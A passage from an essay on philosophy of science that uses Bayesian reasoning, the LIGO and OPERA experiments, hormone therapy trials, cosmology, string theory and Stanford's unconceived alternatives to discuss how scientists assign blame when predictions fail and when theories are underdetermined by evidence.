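Blaming the extract becomes less reasonable each time she does it. If H is true, a trial can fail only because its auxiliary assumption is false, which has a probability of 0.4. A failure is therefore 0.4 times as likely if H is true as if it is false, so each failure multiplies the odds of H by 0.4. If every new laboratory uses its own batch of extract, again with a 0.6 chance of being fresh, four successive failures lower the probability of H from 0.9 to 0.78, 0.59, 0.37 and then 0.19. She should then think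 that the coating probably does nothing, even though she never found out which batches were stale.

This requires the batches to be independent. If all the laboratories bought from the same bad supplier, she would learn little new from the later failures.

Michael Strevens published a general formula in 2001. For independent H and A it reads:

probability of H after = probability of H before × (1 − P(A)) ÷ (1 − P(A) × P(H))

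Strevens assumed that a failed prediction affects H only by showing that H and A are not both true. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that this assumption is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. When a prediction fails, scientists usually observe something specific instead, and that observation may fit some of the remaining possibilities much better than others.

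Dorling's own example shows how much this can matter. According to old astronomical records, the Moon is gradually speeding up in the sky. In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the whole effect from Newton's theory, and astronomers celebrated. In 1853 Adams found a mistake in the derivation. Once he corrected it, the theory explained only about 6 of the 10 units of acceleration that astronomers observed. The observation now contradicted Newton's theory, but astronomers hardly worried. They blamed the assumption that tides and similar influences do not noticeably slow the Earth's rotation. If the days are getting longer, the Moon will appear to speed up.

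Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, gives Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the assumption about tides 0.6, the same figures as in the bean example. After the failed test, the probability of Newton's theory falls only to 0.897, while that of the assumption falls to 0.003. Newton's theory loses so little because few of its rivals could explain the Moon's extra acceleration either. Dorling estimates that only about 2% of them, weighted by plausibility, would have predicted it without help from the tides. In the bean example, the obvious rival to "the coating works" is "the coating does nothing", which does predict the failed trial.

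Surprisingly, the assumption about tides takes most of the blame even when it starts out more probable than Newton's theory. If Dorling swaps the figures, so that the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the assumption falls to 0.067. A theory escapes blame mainly because its competitors do no better. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer under capitalism. Marx's theory lacked this protection because other economic theories could accommodate rising wages.

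### When it is rational to protect a belief

Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that people can be reasoning correctly when they explain away unwelcome evidence, a habit psychologists have often treated as a flaw. It is rational to protect a central belief when that belief starts out very probable, only a few alternative auxiliary assumptions are plausible, and those alternatives would make the surprising observation almost certain. The Neptune case meets all three conditions. Newton's laws had an excellent record, an unseen planet was an obvious candidate, and a planet in the right place would produce the deviations astronomers had measured.

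Gershman cites evidence that people reason this way from childhood. In one experiment, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, not that it worked at random. On this account, an "ad hoc" assumption is just one that was improbable beforehand and fits the new evidence very well. Some ad hoc assumptions are good ones. Astronomers used the same kind of reasoning to propose Vulcan and Neptune, but the evidence turned out differently.

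Gershman says that the resulting beliefs can be preposterous. In the bean example, suppose a believer in the coating distrusts other laboratories and gives each one only a 0.1 chance of having done its trial properly. Each failure then multiplies the odds of H by 0.9 instead of 0.4, so it takes 21 failures to bring the believer's odds from 9 to 1 down to even. This reasoning follows Bayes's rule, so the mistake, if there is one, is the believer's low opinion of other laboratories.

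Mayo argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997) that the Bayesian account may describe how scientists with certain beliefs would distribute the blame, but does not settle which hypothesis they *ought* to reject. Scientists often do settle this by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010), which takes a Popperian view, also argues that auxiliary assumptions can pass or fail tests of their own, and that scientists can use those results to decide where to look for the error.

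A Bayesian can accept this advice and calculate how much it helps. If the second laboratory had checked its extract beforehand and raised the probability that it was fresh from 0.6 to 0.95, a single failed trial would have lowered the coating's probability from 0.9 to 0.31 instead of to 0.78.

### Testing the assumptions one by one

Few scientists work as hard to check their background assumptions as those at LIGO, a pair of American observatories that detect gravitational waves, ripples in space produced by events such as black hole collisions. Each observatory has two arms four kilometres long, and a passing wave changes their relative length by about one part in 10^21. Treating a signal as a gravitational wave therefore means assuming that nothing local moved the mirrors, and many things can. *Characterising Transient Noise in the LIGO Detectors* (Nuttall, 2018) reports that each site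 has more than 200,000 additional channels of data on the equipment and its surroundings. When a blip appears in the main output, software checks the other channels for blips at the same time.

In the summer of 2017, one observatory, at Hanford in Washington state, kept recording blips that coincided with sounds on a microphone at the end of one arm. Staff had seen ravens there. They found peck marks the size of a raven's beak in the ice on pipes that vented nitrogen, and they produced matching noise by chipping at the ice themselves. The pecking shook the pipes, the pipes shook the vacuum chamber, and stray laser light scattered off the moving parts. At the other site, in Livingston, Louisiana, a group of blips began when a compressor switched on. These blips disappeared after engineers changed the electrical grounding of some nearby equipment.

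In both cases a correlation in time suggested a possible cause, and the staff tested it by imitating the ravens or altering the wiring. Such an intervention is much better evidence than a correlation alone, because with 200,000 channels some correlations will be accidental.

The method works only on causes that somebody has thought of. Berger, a LIGO physicist, describes a noise at Livingston that staff had been trying to trace since 2015 by switching fans and motors off and on. In May 2022 somebody realised that they had never examined the air-handling system for the offices, and switching it off and on showed that it was the source. *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts of the Fourth Observing Run* (2026) traces another noise to a ventilation unit in a nearby building at Hanford. It also reports that the largest improvements have generally come from changing how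 vibrations get into the detector, not from silencing their source alone. Such changes also make the detector safer against vibrations from sources nobody has listed.

Particle physicists reduce the problem further by testing two theories with the same auxiliary assumptions. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018) describes how they did this in the search for the Higgs boson, a particle that the standard theory of particle physics needed and that physicists found in 2012 at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. They predicted how many events of a certain kind they should see with and without the particle, using the same assumptions about the detector both times. They had also tested each of those assumptions under several conditions, in some cases before the accelerator existed. A fault in a shared assumption can still mislead them, but only if it happens to favour one theory. This method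 would not have settled Duhem's doubts about Foucault's experiment, because the assumption he questioned, about water attracting particles, belonged to only one of the theories.

A widely publicised recent case of misplaced blame began in September 2011. OPERA, an experiment beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, about 730 kilometres away, were arriving some 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, and according to relativity nothing should travel faster than light. The team had measured about 16,000 neutrinos over three years. The early arrival was six times the estimated uncertainty, so chance was not a plausible explanation. After looking for an error for months and finding none, the team asked other physicists to help.

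Most physicists assumed, with good reason, that there was a fault in the equipment before anyone had found one. In 1987, neutrinos and light from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away had reached Earth within hours of each other. At the speed OPERA reported, the neutrinos should have arrived about four years before the light. The star's neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so the comparison left a little room for doubt. Suppose a physicist had given relativity a probability of 0.999 and the soundness of OPERA's timing 0.95 (both numbers are invented). By Strevens's formula, the report should have lowered the first to about 0.98 and the second to about 0.02.

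But a low probability could not reveal a fault in the timing, so the team went on testing its assumptions. It suspected the neutrino pulses, which lasted so much longer than 60 nanoseconds that the arrival time had to be inferred statistically. In the autumn CERN sent pulses only about three nanoseconds long, and the neutrinos still seemed to be about 60 nanoseconds early. This ruled out the long pulses as the cause, but not the rest of the timing system, which was the same as before. Over the winter the team found that an optical fibre carrying the time signal from a GPS receiver was not fully screwed in. The loose connection delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos look early. A clock that ran slightly fast had partly offset the error. In March 2012 ICARUS, another experiment under the same mountain, found that neutrinos from CERN travelled at the speed of light,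 to within its margin of error. By June OPERA's corrected measurements agreed.

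## Assumptions that the available tests cannot check

The bean researcher's excuse grew weaker with every failed trial because each laboratory had its own batch of extract. Suppose instead that all the laboratories buy from one supplier, whose extract is either fresh or stale. If we start with the same probabilities, 0.9 that her hypothesis is true and 0.6 that the extract is fresh, the first failure still lowers the probability of her hypothesis to 0.78. The second failure doesn't change it, because either the coating works and the extract is stale, or the coating is useless and the extract could be in either condition, and another failure is equally likely in every case. After a hundred failures the probability is still 0.78, whereas with separate batches four failures would have lowered it to 0.19.

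A false claim can also keep passing its tests because they share a mistaken assumption. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the method used to test it has a 20% chance of a flaw that produces a positive result whether or not the claim is true. Without the flaw, the method always gives the right answer. One positive study raises the claim's probability to 83%. If each later study has its own independent 20% chance of a flaw, three positive results raise the probability to 99%. If all the studies use the same method, the probability stays at 83% however many teams repeat the work, and anyone who counts the results as independent evidence will be overconfident.

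Researchers cannot check some assumptions because they concern things that nobody recorded or places from which no signal can reach us. Other assumptions go unchecked because every study in a field makes them, or because researchers must make them before they can test anything at all.

### What more data would not settle

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if an unlimited supply of the same kind of data would determine its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a quantity that is not identifiable. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She may have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or some other combination. Checking the total again would not show which combination she bought, but an itemised receipt would.

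The same article describes a correlation between violent video games and aggression in the playground. The games may make children aggressive, aggressive children may like the games, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both. A larger survey would measure the correlation more precisely but would not help researchers choose between these explanations. Researchers who want to infer a cause from such data usually assume that, once they have adjusted for what they recorded, such as age and family income, nothing unmeasured influences both playing the games and aggression. They cannot confirm this from the data, which contain no information about factors that nobody recorded.

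Missing answers raise a similar problem. Suppose researchers send a question to 1,000 people, 800 answer, and 60% of those say yes. If the researchers report that 60% of the whole group would say yes, they are assuming that the 200 who didn't answer resemble the rest. Statisticians often make the more flexible assumption that answers are "missing at random", meaning that the chance of a missing answer depends only on things the researchers recorded. The answers they received cannot show whether this is true. The assumption is especially risky if the question was whether people trust researchers, because people who don't may be less likely to answer.

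The researchers can avoid the assumption by reporting bounds. Of the people who answered, 480 said yes. If all 200 silent people would have said no, the true share is 48%, and if all would have said yes, it is 68%. Without further assumptions, the data cannot settle whether a majority would say yes. The gap of 20 percentage points comes entirely from the missing fifth of the answers, so a survey of ten million people with the same response rate would have the same gap. The economist Charles Manski has long argued for starting with bounds like these and then showing how far each added assumption narrows them.

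### Errors that a whole field shares

Errors tend to cancel out over many studies if they are independent and equally likely in either direction, and people who expect science to correct itself often assume that they are. This is roughly true of random errors. If each study is typically off by 10 units, the average of 100 independent studies is typically off by 1. But if every study also has the same upward bias of 5 units, the average will stay about 5 units too high. Because the studies agree closely, researchers will then believe they know the value to within a unit or two.

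Agley, Deemer and Allison (2025), in *“Non-Markovian” and “Directional” Errors Inhibit Scientific Self-Correction*, named two kinds of error that do not cancel out. A non-Markovian error makes further errors more likely in later studies. For example, other teams may adopt an incorrect method because the first team published it unchallenged. The name comes from probability theory, where the next step of a Markov process depends only on its present state and not on its history. A directional error pushes many studies the same way without any of them copying another. This can happen when everyone in a field assumes that what they study is good for people.

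Their example is the idea that gardening prevents or treats obesity. In Sensible Medicine's *Errors in Science*, they argue that no study has shown such an effect. Yet a 2023 review listed improved body mass index (BMI) among the benefits of school gardening. Some of the studies it cited had not measured BMI, some had found no change in it, and some had not analysed gardening as a main treatment. A 2025 review of gardening and cancer prevention cited the 2023 review as evidence of improved BMI. It also cited one of the earlier review's sources, which had found no association between changes in gardening and changes in BMI.

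This error would be easy to expose, because anyone can read the cited papers and a randomized trial could test the claim itself. The example shows how citation can multiply a mistake, but a single topic can't show how often that happens. In a reply, Alex Byrnes added that some errors are neither random nor accidental, and that an intentional error need not be fraud. Such non-random errors will not cancel out either.

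### Hormone therapy and the heart

A much more serious shared error concerned hormone therapy for menopause. Doctors prescribe oestrogen for hot flushes and other symptoms, often with a second hormone, a progestogen. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) reports that US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. Part of the appeal was a supposed benefit to the heart. Observational studies, which compare people who took a treatment with people who did not, kept finding less heart disease among hormone users. A 1998 analysis that pooled these studies estimated the risk at 0.70 times that of non-users for women taking oestrogen alone and 0.66 times for women taking both hormones.

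The agreement was never complete. *Estrogen replacement therapy and coronary heart disease* (1991) covered five hospital-based studies whose results were inconsistent but mostly showed no effect. According to the review, these studies were difficult to interpret because suitable comparison patients are hard to choose in a hospital. A randomized trial in 2,763 women who already had heart disease also found no overall benefit, and it found an apparent increase in risk during the first year. Some researchers then reanalysed their observational data and found an early increase in risk only in women with previous heart disease, which led to speculation that healthy women were safe.

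The Women's Health Initiative tested this in 16,608 mostly healthy American women aged 50 to 79. It assigned them at random to a combined hormone pill or a placebo, so income and healthy habits could not influence who took hormones. The trial's monitoring board recommended stopping it in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years. According to *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002), the rate of heart disease was 1.29 times as high in the hormone group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.63. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were 7 more cases of heart disease, 8 more strokes and 8 more invasive breast cancers, but 5 fewer hip fractures. The evidence of harm to the heart was fairly weak because the interval almost reached 1, but the evidence against the expected benefit was much stronger because the expected ratio of 0.66 was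 far outside the interval.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the disagreement, and more than one may be right. The simplest is that women who chose hormones were already healthier or better off. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* mentions one study in which adjusting for socioeconomic status gave results similar to those of the trials.

Suissa blames "immortal time bias" in many of the studies. One study followed 1,098 women after heart bypass surgery and reported 62% lower mortality among hormone users. But 50 of the 92 users had started hormones at some point after the operation. A woman who had surgery in 1972 and started hormones in 1982 counted as a user for all ten years in between, even though she had to survive those years to become a user.

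To show how large this bias can be, Suissa uses rounded figures from a study of inhaled steroids for lung disease. There were 12,000 users and 12,000 non-users, and each group contributed 9,000 person-years of follow-up (one person-year is one person followed for one year). With 1,000 deaths among users and 1,400 among non-users, the users' death rate was 0.71 times that of non-users. If users waited an average of 45 days for their first prescription, 1,500 of their person-years came before they started the drug, when they could not have died as users. Moving these years to the non-users' side gives 1,000 deaths in 7,500 person-years for users and 1,400 in 10,500 for non-users. Both rates equal 13.3 per 100 person-years, so the benefit disappears.

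Another explanation is that hormones raise the risk of heart disease mainly in the first years of use. Many women in the observational studies had been taking them for years when follow-up began, so the studies missed much of the early harm. Prentice, Langer and colleagues (2005), in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, compared the trial with an observational study of 53,054 women from the same programme. When they adjusted only for age, the observational risk ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots in the veins were 39% to 48% lower than the trial's. When they also adjusted for other differences between the women and for the time since starting hormones, most of the gap disappeared, although some remained for stroke.

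Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the studies that had suggested a benefit. They treated it as a series of trials comparing women who started hormones with women who did not. The risk of heart disease was 1.42 times as high among starters in the first two years and 0.96 times as high over the whole period. Much of the error therefore lay in how researchers had analysed the data rather than in the data themselves. But the team already knew the trial's result, and the confidence interval for the first two years ran from 0.92 to 2.20. It is hard to say whether anyone would have trusted this analysis in 1998.

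The women's ages may matter too. Participants in the trial were 63 on average, and many were long past menopause. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives the trial's risk ratios for heart disease as 0.89 for women less than 10 years past menopause, 1.22 for those 10 to 19 years past it, and 1.71 for the rest. If this pattern is real, the observational studies were less wrong about younger women than the headline result suggested. It is still uncertain whether hormones protect younger women's hearts, because in the reanalysis by Hernán and colleagues, the ratio for women within 10 years of menopause was 0.84, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.14.

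Hormone therapy prescriptions fell sharply in every age group after 2002, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025), and oestrogen products carried a boxed warning, the most serious kind in the United States. In February 2026 the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved new labels for six products without the boxed statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia. The agency cited randomized studies in which women who started treatment within 10 years of menopause had fewer fractures and lower mortality, but it did not claim a heart benefit. Skyscape's *Hormone Replacement Therapies Can Help Women with Bothersome Menopausal Symptoms* (2026) explains that the cardiovascular and breast cancer risks remain in a less prominent part of the label.

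### Working around an unchecked assumption

Randomization exposed the error about hormones because it did not depend on the suspect assumptions. Researchers cannot always use it, since nobody can assign people to smoke for thirty years. They can, however, calculate how badly an assumption would have to fail to overturn a result. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a measure of this in 2017, the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is:

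E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If a treatment appears to double a risk, an unmeasured common cause could explain the whole association if it were about 3.41 times as common among treated people as among untreated people and also multiplied the risk by about 3.41. If one of these links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. The 3.41 figure, which is 2 + √2, is called the E-value.

To calculate an E-value for a risk ratio below 1, researchers first take its reciprocal. The pooled figure of 0.66 for combined hormones becomes 1.52, which gives an E-value of 2.4. This means that only a fairly strong common cause could explain the benefit away, which might have reassured a reader in 1998. But the E-value covers only common causes, so a high one does not rule out other errors such as immortal time bias and missed early harm.

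A negative control, which looks for an effect where the treatment could not plausibly have one, can reveal a bias without identifying its source. In the 1980s Diana Petitti and colleagues found that oestrogen users had lower death rates from accidents, suicide and homicide as well as from heart disease. Oestrogen is unlikely to prevent homicides, so the users probably differed from other women in some way the researchers had not measured. Finding no effect in a negative control is weaker evidence that a study is unbiased, because a bias may distort the results for heart disease but not for accidents.

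Researchers can also combine methods that have different weaknesses. In the earlier example with even odds and a 20% chance of a flaw, a second positive result from the same method leaves the probability that the claim is true at 83%, whereas one from a method with an independent flaw raises it to 96%. The physicist Jean Perrin used this approach in the early twentieth century to argue that atoms exist. He collected about a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, using phenomena such as the jostling of tiny particles in water, radioactivity and the blue of the sky. The estimates roughly agreed, which would be a strange coincidence if atoms did not exist. The argument depends on the methods having separate flaws, and researchers can be wrong about that too.

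### Places that no observer can see

No signal travels faster than light, so an observer can have evidence only about events in her past light cone, the region from which light or something slower could have reached her. In 1977 the philosopher David Malament conjectured that this limit would leave nearly every observer unable to work out the overall shape of spacetime, and J. B. Manchak proved it in 2009. Butterfield (2014), in *On Under-determination in Cosmology*, explains that in almost every spacetime that general relativity allows, no observer could ever gather enough evidence to rule out living in a very different one. The exceptions are spacetimes in which some observer's past light cone contains every event, including those in her own future.

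In the proof, Manchak builds the rival spacetime from infinitely many copies of the original. He picks one past light cone in each copy so that together the cones cover the whole original. He then cuts slits outside these cones and joins the copies through the slits, with further copies in between, like shirts on a clothesline. Every observer in the original has a counterpart in the chain with exactly the same past. The chain as a whole has a different shape, but the geometry around each point is the same, so no local experiment can reveal the difference. Manchak later showed that the rival can also lack certain global properties of the original, such as looking the same in every direction from every point.

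Linford (2026), in *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, applies such results to whether all of physical reality had a beginning. He argues that a beginning requires at least that every path runs out when traced into the past and that there is a consistent order of earlier and later throughout spacetime. But Manchak's 2016 theorem implies that every spacetime is observationally indistinguishable from another that lacks such an order. Even the best possible astronomical data would therefore not prove that everything began with the Big Bang.

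Most physicists would probably dismiss a universe of stitched-together copies as unphysical. Butterfield replies that even if the construction is artificial, the features it produces may not be rare among the solutions of general relativity. Cosmologists might appeal instead to the cosmological principle, that the universe is much the same everywhere and in all directions on large enough scales. Butterfield finds good evidence for this within the observable universe, which contains thousands of regions some 300 million light years across, about the scale at which clumps of galaxies average out. He is much more doubtful that it holds for the whole universe.

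The extension may be a sensible guess, but nobody could correct it if it were wrong. This hardly affects working cosmologists, because an error about regions that never affect anyone's observations will never make a prediction fail. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) restates the theorems but places the current disputes in cosmology elsewhere.

### The dispute over string theory and the multiverse

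Physicists have argued more fiercely about whether to accept theories that they cannot yet test. String theory tries to unite gravity with quantum physics by treating particles as tiny vibrating strings. In its usual form, the strings are about 10^-35 metres long, and seeing them directly would take roughly 10^15 times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. The theory also seems to allow a vast number of possible universes, commonly estimated at 10^500. In some versions of cosmic inflation, many of these would exist, forming a multiverse that includes our universe and others that we cannot see.

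In a 2014 article in *Nature*, the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk objected to the suggestion that a sufficiently elegant and explanatory theory need not be tested experimentally. They wanted supporters of such a theory to say what evidence would persuade them it was wrong. They also complained that when the Large Hadron Collider failed to find the particles predicted by supersymmetry, an idea closely linked to string theory, theorists could move the prediction to higher energies. Ellis and Silk feared that relaxing the requirement for testing would make it harder to defend science against its opponents.

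The philosopher Richard Dawid had defended string theorists a year earlier in *String Theory and the Scientific Method*. He argued that physicists can have reasons to trust a theory before they test it. For example, they may have failed to find alternatives, the theory may explain things it was not designed to explain, or its research tradition may have a record of success. The standard model of particle physics won support on similar grounds and then passed its tests. Dawid does not think such reasons replace experiments. The argument from past success is the most interesting, because it treats physicists' judgement as having a measurable record. But the record is short, and experiments guided the development of the standard model far more than they have guided string theory.

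In *Beyond Falsifiability* (2018), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that the multiverse is a consequence of other theories, which scientists can judge in the ordinary way by how well they explain the data. Physicists do not call general relativity unscientific for describing the inside of black holes, from which nobody could send back a report. Carroll adds that the existence of other universes would affect how physicists should explain this one. In 1987 Steven Weinberg argued that if the energy of empty space varies between universes, observers should expect to find a small value, because a large one would prevent galaxies from forming. Astronomers found evidence for a small positive value in 1998. Critics reply that the strength of this evidence depends on how the values are distributed across universes that nobody can observe.

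Carroll is right that one untestable consequence does not make a theory unscientific, but his comparison with general relativity is less helpful for deciding how much to believe in the multiverse. General relativity has passed many demanding tests, so it is reasonable to trust it about the inside of a black hole. The theories that imply a multiverse have no comparable record. Physicists can still investigate the idea and give it some probability, but Ellis and Silk have good reason to object if anyone calls it established. If the multiverse does not exist, physicists will probably discover this only by refuting one of the theories that imply it.

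### What testing takes for granted

Every test relies on some assumption about how observed cases resemble unobserved ones. Hume's problem was how to justify that assumption. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman added a "new riddle": it is not even clear what the assumption is. He illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". In a version with an updated date, an object is grue if it is green and first examined before 2100, or blue and not examined before 2100.

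An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make the same prediction for every test before 2100, so by Bayes's rule no such test can change the odds between them. They disagree about emeralds first examined later, which should be green on the first hypothesis and blue on the second. A green emerald first examined in 2100 would refute the grue hypothesis, but not a version with the date set at 2200.

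Goodman argued that having a date in its definition does not set "grue" apart from "green". He introduced a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" with a date, as grue if first examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise. Goodman proposed that people should generalise with words that, like "green", have a history of successful use in predictions. This describes quite well what people do, but it does not answer Hume, because it takes past success as a guide to the future.

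Scientists face a practical version of the grue riddle whenever they decide how far a result extends. The finding that combined hormones did not protect the heart came from women with an average age of 63. It fits both "hormones do not protect women's hearts" and "hormones do not protect the hearts of women well past menopause". Unlike with grue, researchers can settle the matter by recruiting younger women, as long as someone thinks age might matter.

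The physicists Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson think science also takes human experience for granted. In *The Blind Spot* (2024) they use temperature as an example. People began with feelings of hot and cold, built thermometers, and eventually explained temperature by the motion of molecules. They argue that nobody could have built or read a thermometer without conscious experience, so it is a mistake to conclude that the motion is real and the feeling is not. They want scientists to stop imagining that they describe the world from outside human experience.

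The book is right that science depends on people who see and feel things. But it does not follow that scientific theories are about experience, or that leaving experience out makes them false. Water, for example, froze at the same temperature before anyone existed to feel cold. The book's argument works better against the philosophical claim that only what physics describes is real, which a physicist can reject without changing any measurements.

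## Rival theories that nobody has thought of

The bean researcher credited the seaweed coating because she never thought of the heating pipe under the trays. Her measurements were accurate, but they supported either explanation equally well. Philosophers call it contrastive underdetermination when the same evidence supports two or more rival theories equally well. This is a separate problem from Duhem's, because someone who always knew which assumption to blame for a failed prediction could still accept a false theory if a better one had not occurred to her.

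In a nineteenth-century passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, John Stuart Mill observed that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes both account for the known facts, and that there are probably a thousand more which "our minds are unfitted to conceive". Duhem contrasted physics with geometry, where refuting one of two contradictory theorems proves the other. In physics, refuting the theory that light is a stream of particles does not prove that it is a wave, since it may be something else.

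However many points we measure, infinitely many curves will fit them. If we measure 0, 1 and 2 at x = 0, 1 and 2, the line y = x fits all three points, and so does the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2). At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. A fourth measurement of 3 rules out that curve, but y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fits all four points. This doesn't show that scientific theories have serious rivals, because hardly anyone would propose the more complicated curves as laws of nature.

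### Theories that make identical predictions

Two theories are empirically equivalent if no possible observation could favour one over the other. In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the example of Newton, who believed that the universe is at rest. Newton's laws make exactly the same predictions if the whole universe is drifting in some direction at a constant speed, so no experiment could have shown whether he was right.

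In *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (2025), Tulodziecki sets out the sceptical argument that philosophers build on such cases. Its first premise is that every theory has incompatible rivals that are empirically equivalent to it. The second is that only agreement with observation can give anyone a reason to believe a theory. If both are true, no evidence can justify believing one theory rather than its rivals. Duhem's problem would support the first premise if defenders of a losing theory could always adjust its auxiliary assumptions so that it matched the winner's predictions. But Laudan pointed out that nobody has proved they can.

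Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked both premises in 1991. Against the first, they pointed out that what scientists can observe changes as instruments improve, and so do the auxiliary assumptions they use to derive predictions. Two theories that are equivalent today may therefore not remain so. For example, Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, gave the same planetary positions as Copernicus's. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured a tiny yearly shift in the position of a star, which the Earth's motion explains and Brahe's system does not. A sceptic can reply that the argument only requires a theory to have some equivalent rival at any given time, and that it need not always be the same one.

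Laudan and Leplin disputed the second premise. They argued that evidence can support one theory more than another even when the two make identical predictions. For example, one of them may follow from a broader theory that has passed many other tests.

It is also hard to show that every theory has such rivals. The philosopher André Kukla proposed making a rival to any theory by keeping all its observable consequences and saying that the theory is false, or that powerful beings are arranging everyone's experiences to make it look true. But these rivals give as much reason to doubt that there is a table in the room as to doubt physics. Van Fraassen's example has a different weakness, since a follower of Newton can decline to say how fast the universe is moving. A few cases are more serious, such as the indistinguishable universes in Manchak's theorem, but they come from highly mathematical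 physics. Most philosophers therefore side with Philip Kitcher, who asked sceptics to "give us a rival explanation" before expecting anyone to give up a belief.

When scientists have several rival theories, many philosophers hope that theoretical virtues, such as simplicity, explanatory power and fit with other theories, can decide between them. Tulodziecki doubts that any general argument could show that they can. Real scientific disputes are serious because all the contenders have virtues, so it rarely helps to say that the better theory is the one that has them. On her "Epistemic Labour View", a virtue counts in a theory's favour when it helps scientists reach their goals at the time, and only the history of each dispute can show whether it did. This seems right about disputes between known theories, but scientists can't compare the virtues of a theory that nobody has proposed.

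### Darwin's theory of heredity

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks Kitcher's demand misses the more worrying case. A rival need not be empirically equivalent to cause trouble. It is enough that the evidence collected so far supports it about as well as the accepted theory, and that nobody has thought of it. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, restates an argument he first made in 2001, which runs roughly as follows:

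1. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals. This is reliable only if they have considered all the serious ones.
2. In the past, scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious rivals that the evidence of the time supported reasonably well, and that later scientists accepted.
3. Scientists today are probably no better at thinking of every possibility.
4. So there are probably unconceived alternatives to today's theories too.

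The history of mechanics illustrates the second premise. When people accepted Aristotle's account of motion, the evidence they had also supported Descartes's, which nobody had yet conceived. The same happened with Descartes's account and Newton's, and then with Newton's and modern physics.

Stanford's best-known example is pangenesis, Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which multiply, circulate and collect in the reproductive cells. This explained why children resemble their parents, how a lost limb could grow back (gemmules might gather at the wound) and how a trait could skip a generation (gemmules might lie dormant). Darwin called the theory provisional in public, but wrote privately that if it were stillborn it would, "thank God, at some future time reappear".

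Darwin assumed that a parent's body produces the child's. In modern genetics, both bodies develop from hereditary material that they share, so a mother's brown eyes do not cause her daughter's. According to Novick and Scholl's *Presume It Not*, Darwin failed to see that this kind of theory was a serious contender even when his cousin Francis Galton presented him with one. *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* counts only alternatives that the evidence of the time supported well and that a scientific community later adopted. This excludes Kukla's powerful beings and grue emeralds.

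Novick and Scholl accept that Darwin made this mistake, but deny that biologists in general did. The critic George Henry Lewes admitted in 1868 that pangenesis explained the facts better than any earlier attempt. He still refused to believe it, because nobody had shown that gemmules existed or could do what Darwin needed them to do. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino counted four unknowns in the theory. Both men wanted evidence for a cause beyond its ability to explain the facts. This standard, known as the *vera causa* (true cause) ideal, goes back to Newton.

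Biologists eventually met this standard for DNA. In the 1940s Oswald Avery's group found that DNA extracted from one strain of pneumonia bacteria could give another strain new, heritable traits. Sceptics suspected that traces of protein were responsible. The group treated the extract with an enzyme that destroys DNA but not protein, and the effect disappeared. Later extracts contained no more than 0.02% protein and still worked. At a 1954 symposium someone suggested that the DNA might be protecting a very potent protein, and another biologist proposed using radioactive tracers to test this.

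So biologists could still have been missing an alternative, but a much narrower one, which they knew how to look for. This is a good answer to Stanford where scientists can isolate a cause and change it, or find a natural process that changes it. It also protects only modest claims. The experiments showed only that DNA can transmit some traits, and biologists have since found that chemical marks on DNA may account for some inheritance. The *vera causa* ideal helps much less with the first moments of the universe, which nobody can isolate or alter.

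### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen had raised a similar worry in 1989, without relying on history. Scientists often use inference to the best explanation, in which they think up some hypotheses, rank them by how well they explain the evidence, and conclude that the top one is probably true. But if they never thought of the true hypothesis, they will have picked the best of a bad lot.

A rival theory that nobody has thought of can change the probabilities that Bayes's rule gives for known theories. Suppose two theories start out equally probable, and an experiment then gives a result that had a probability of 0.8 under the first theory and 0.2 under the second. If one of the two must be true, the probability of the first is now 0.80.

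A more cautious scientist might reserve 0.3 of the starting probability for theories nobody has conceived, known collectively as the catch-all, and give the known theories 0.35 each. She now needs the probability of the result if the catch-all is true. Calling it c, the rule gives:

probability of the first theory = (0.35 × 0.8) ÷ (0.35 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.3c) = 0.28 ÷ (0.35 + 0.3c)

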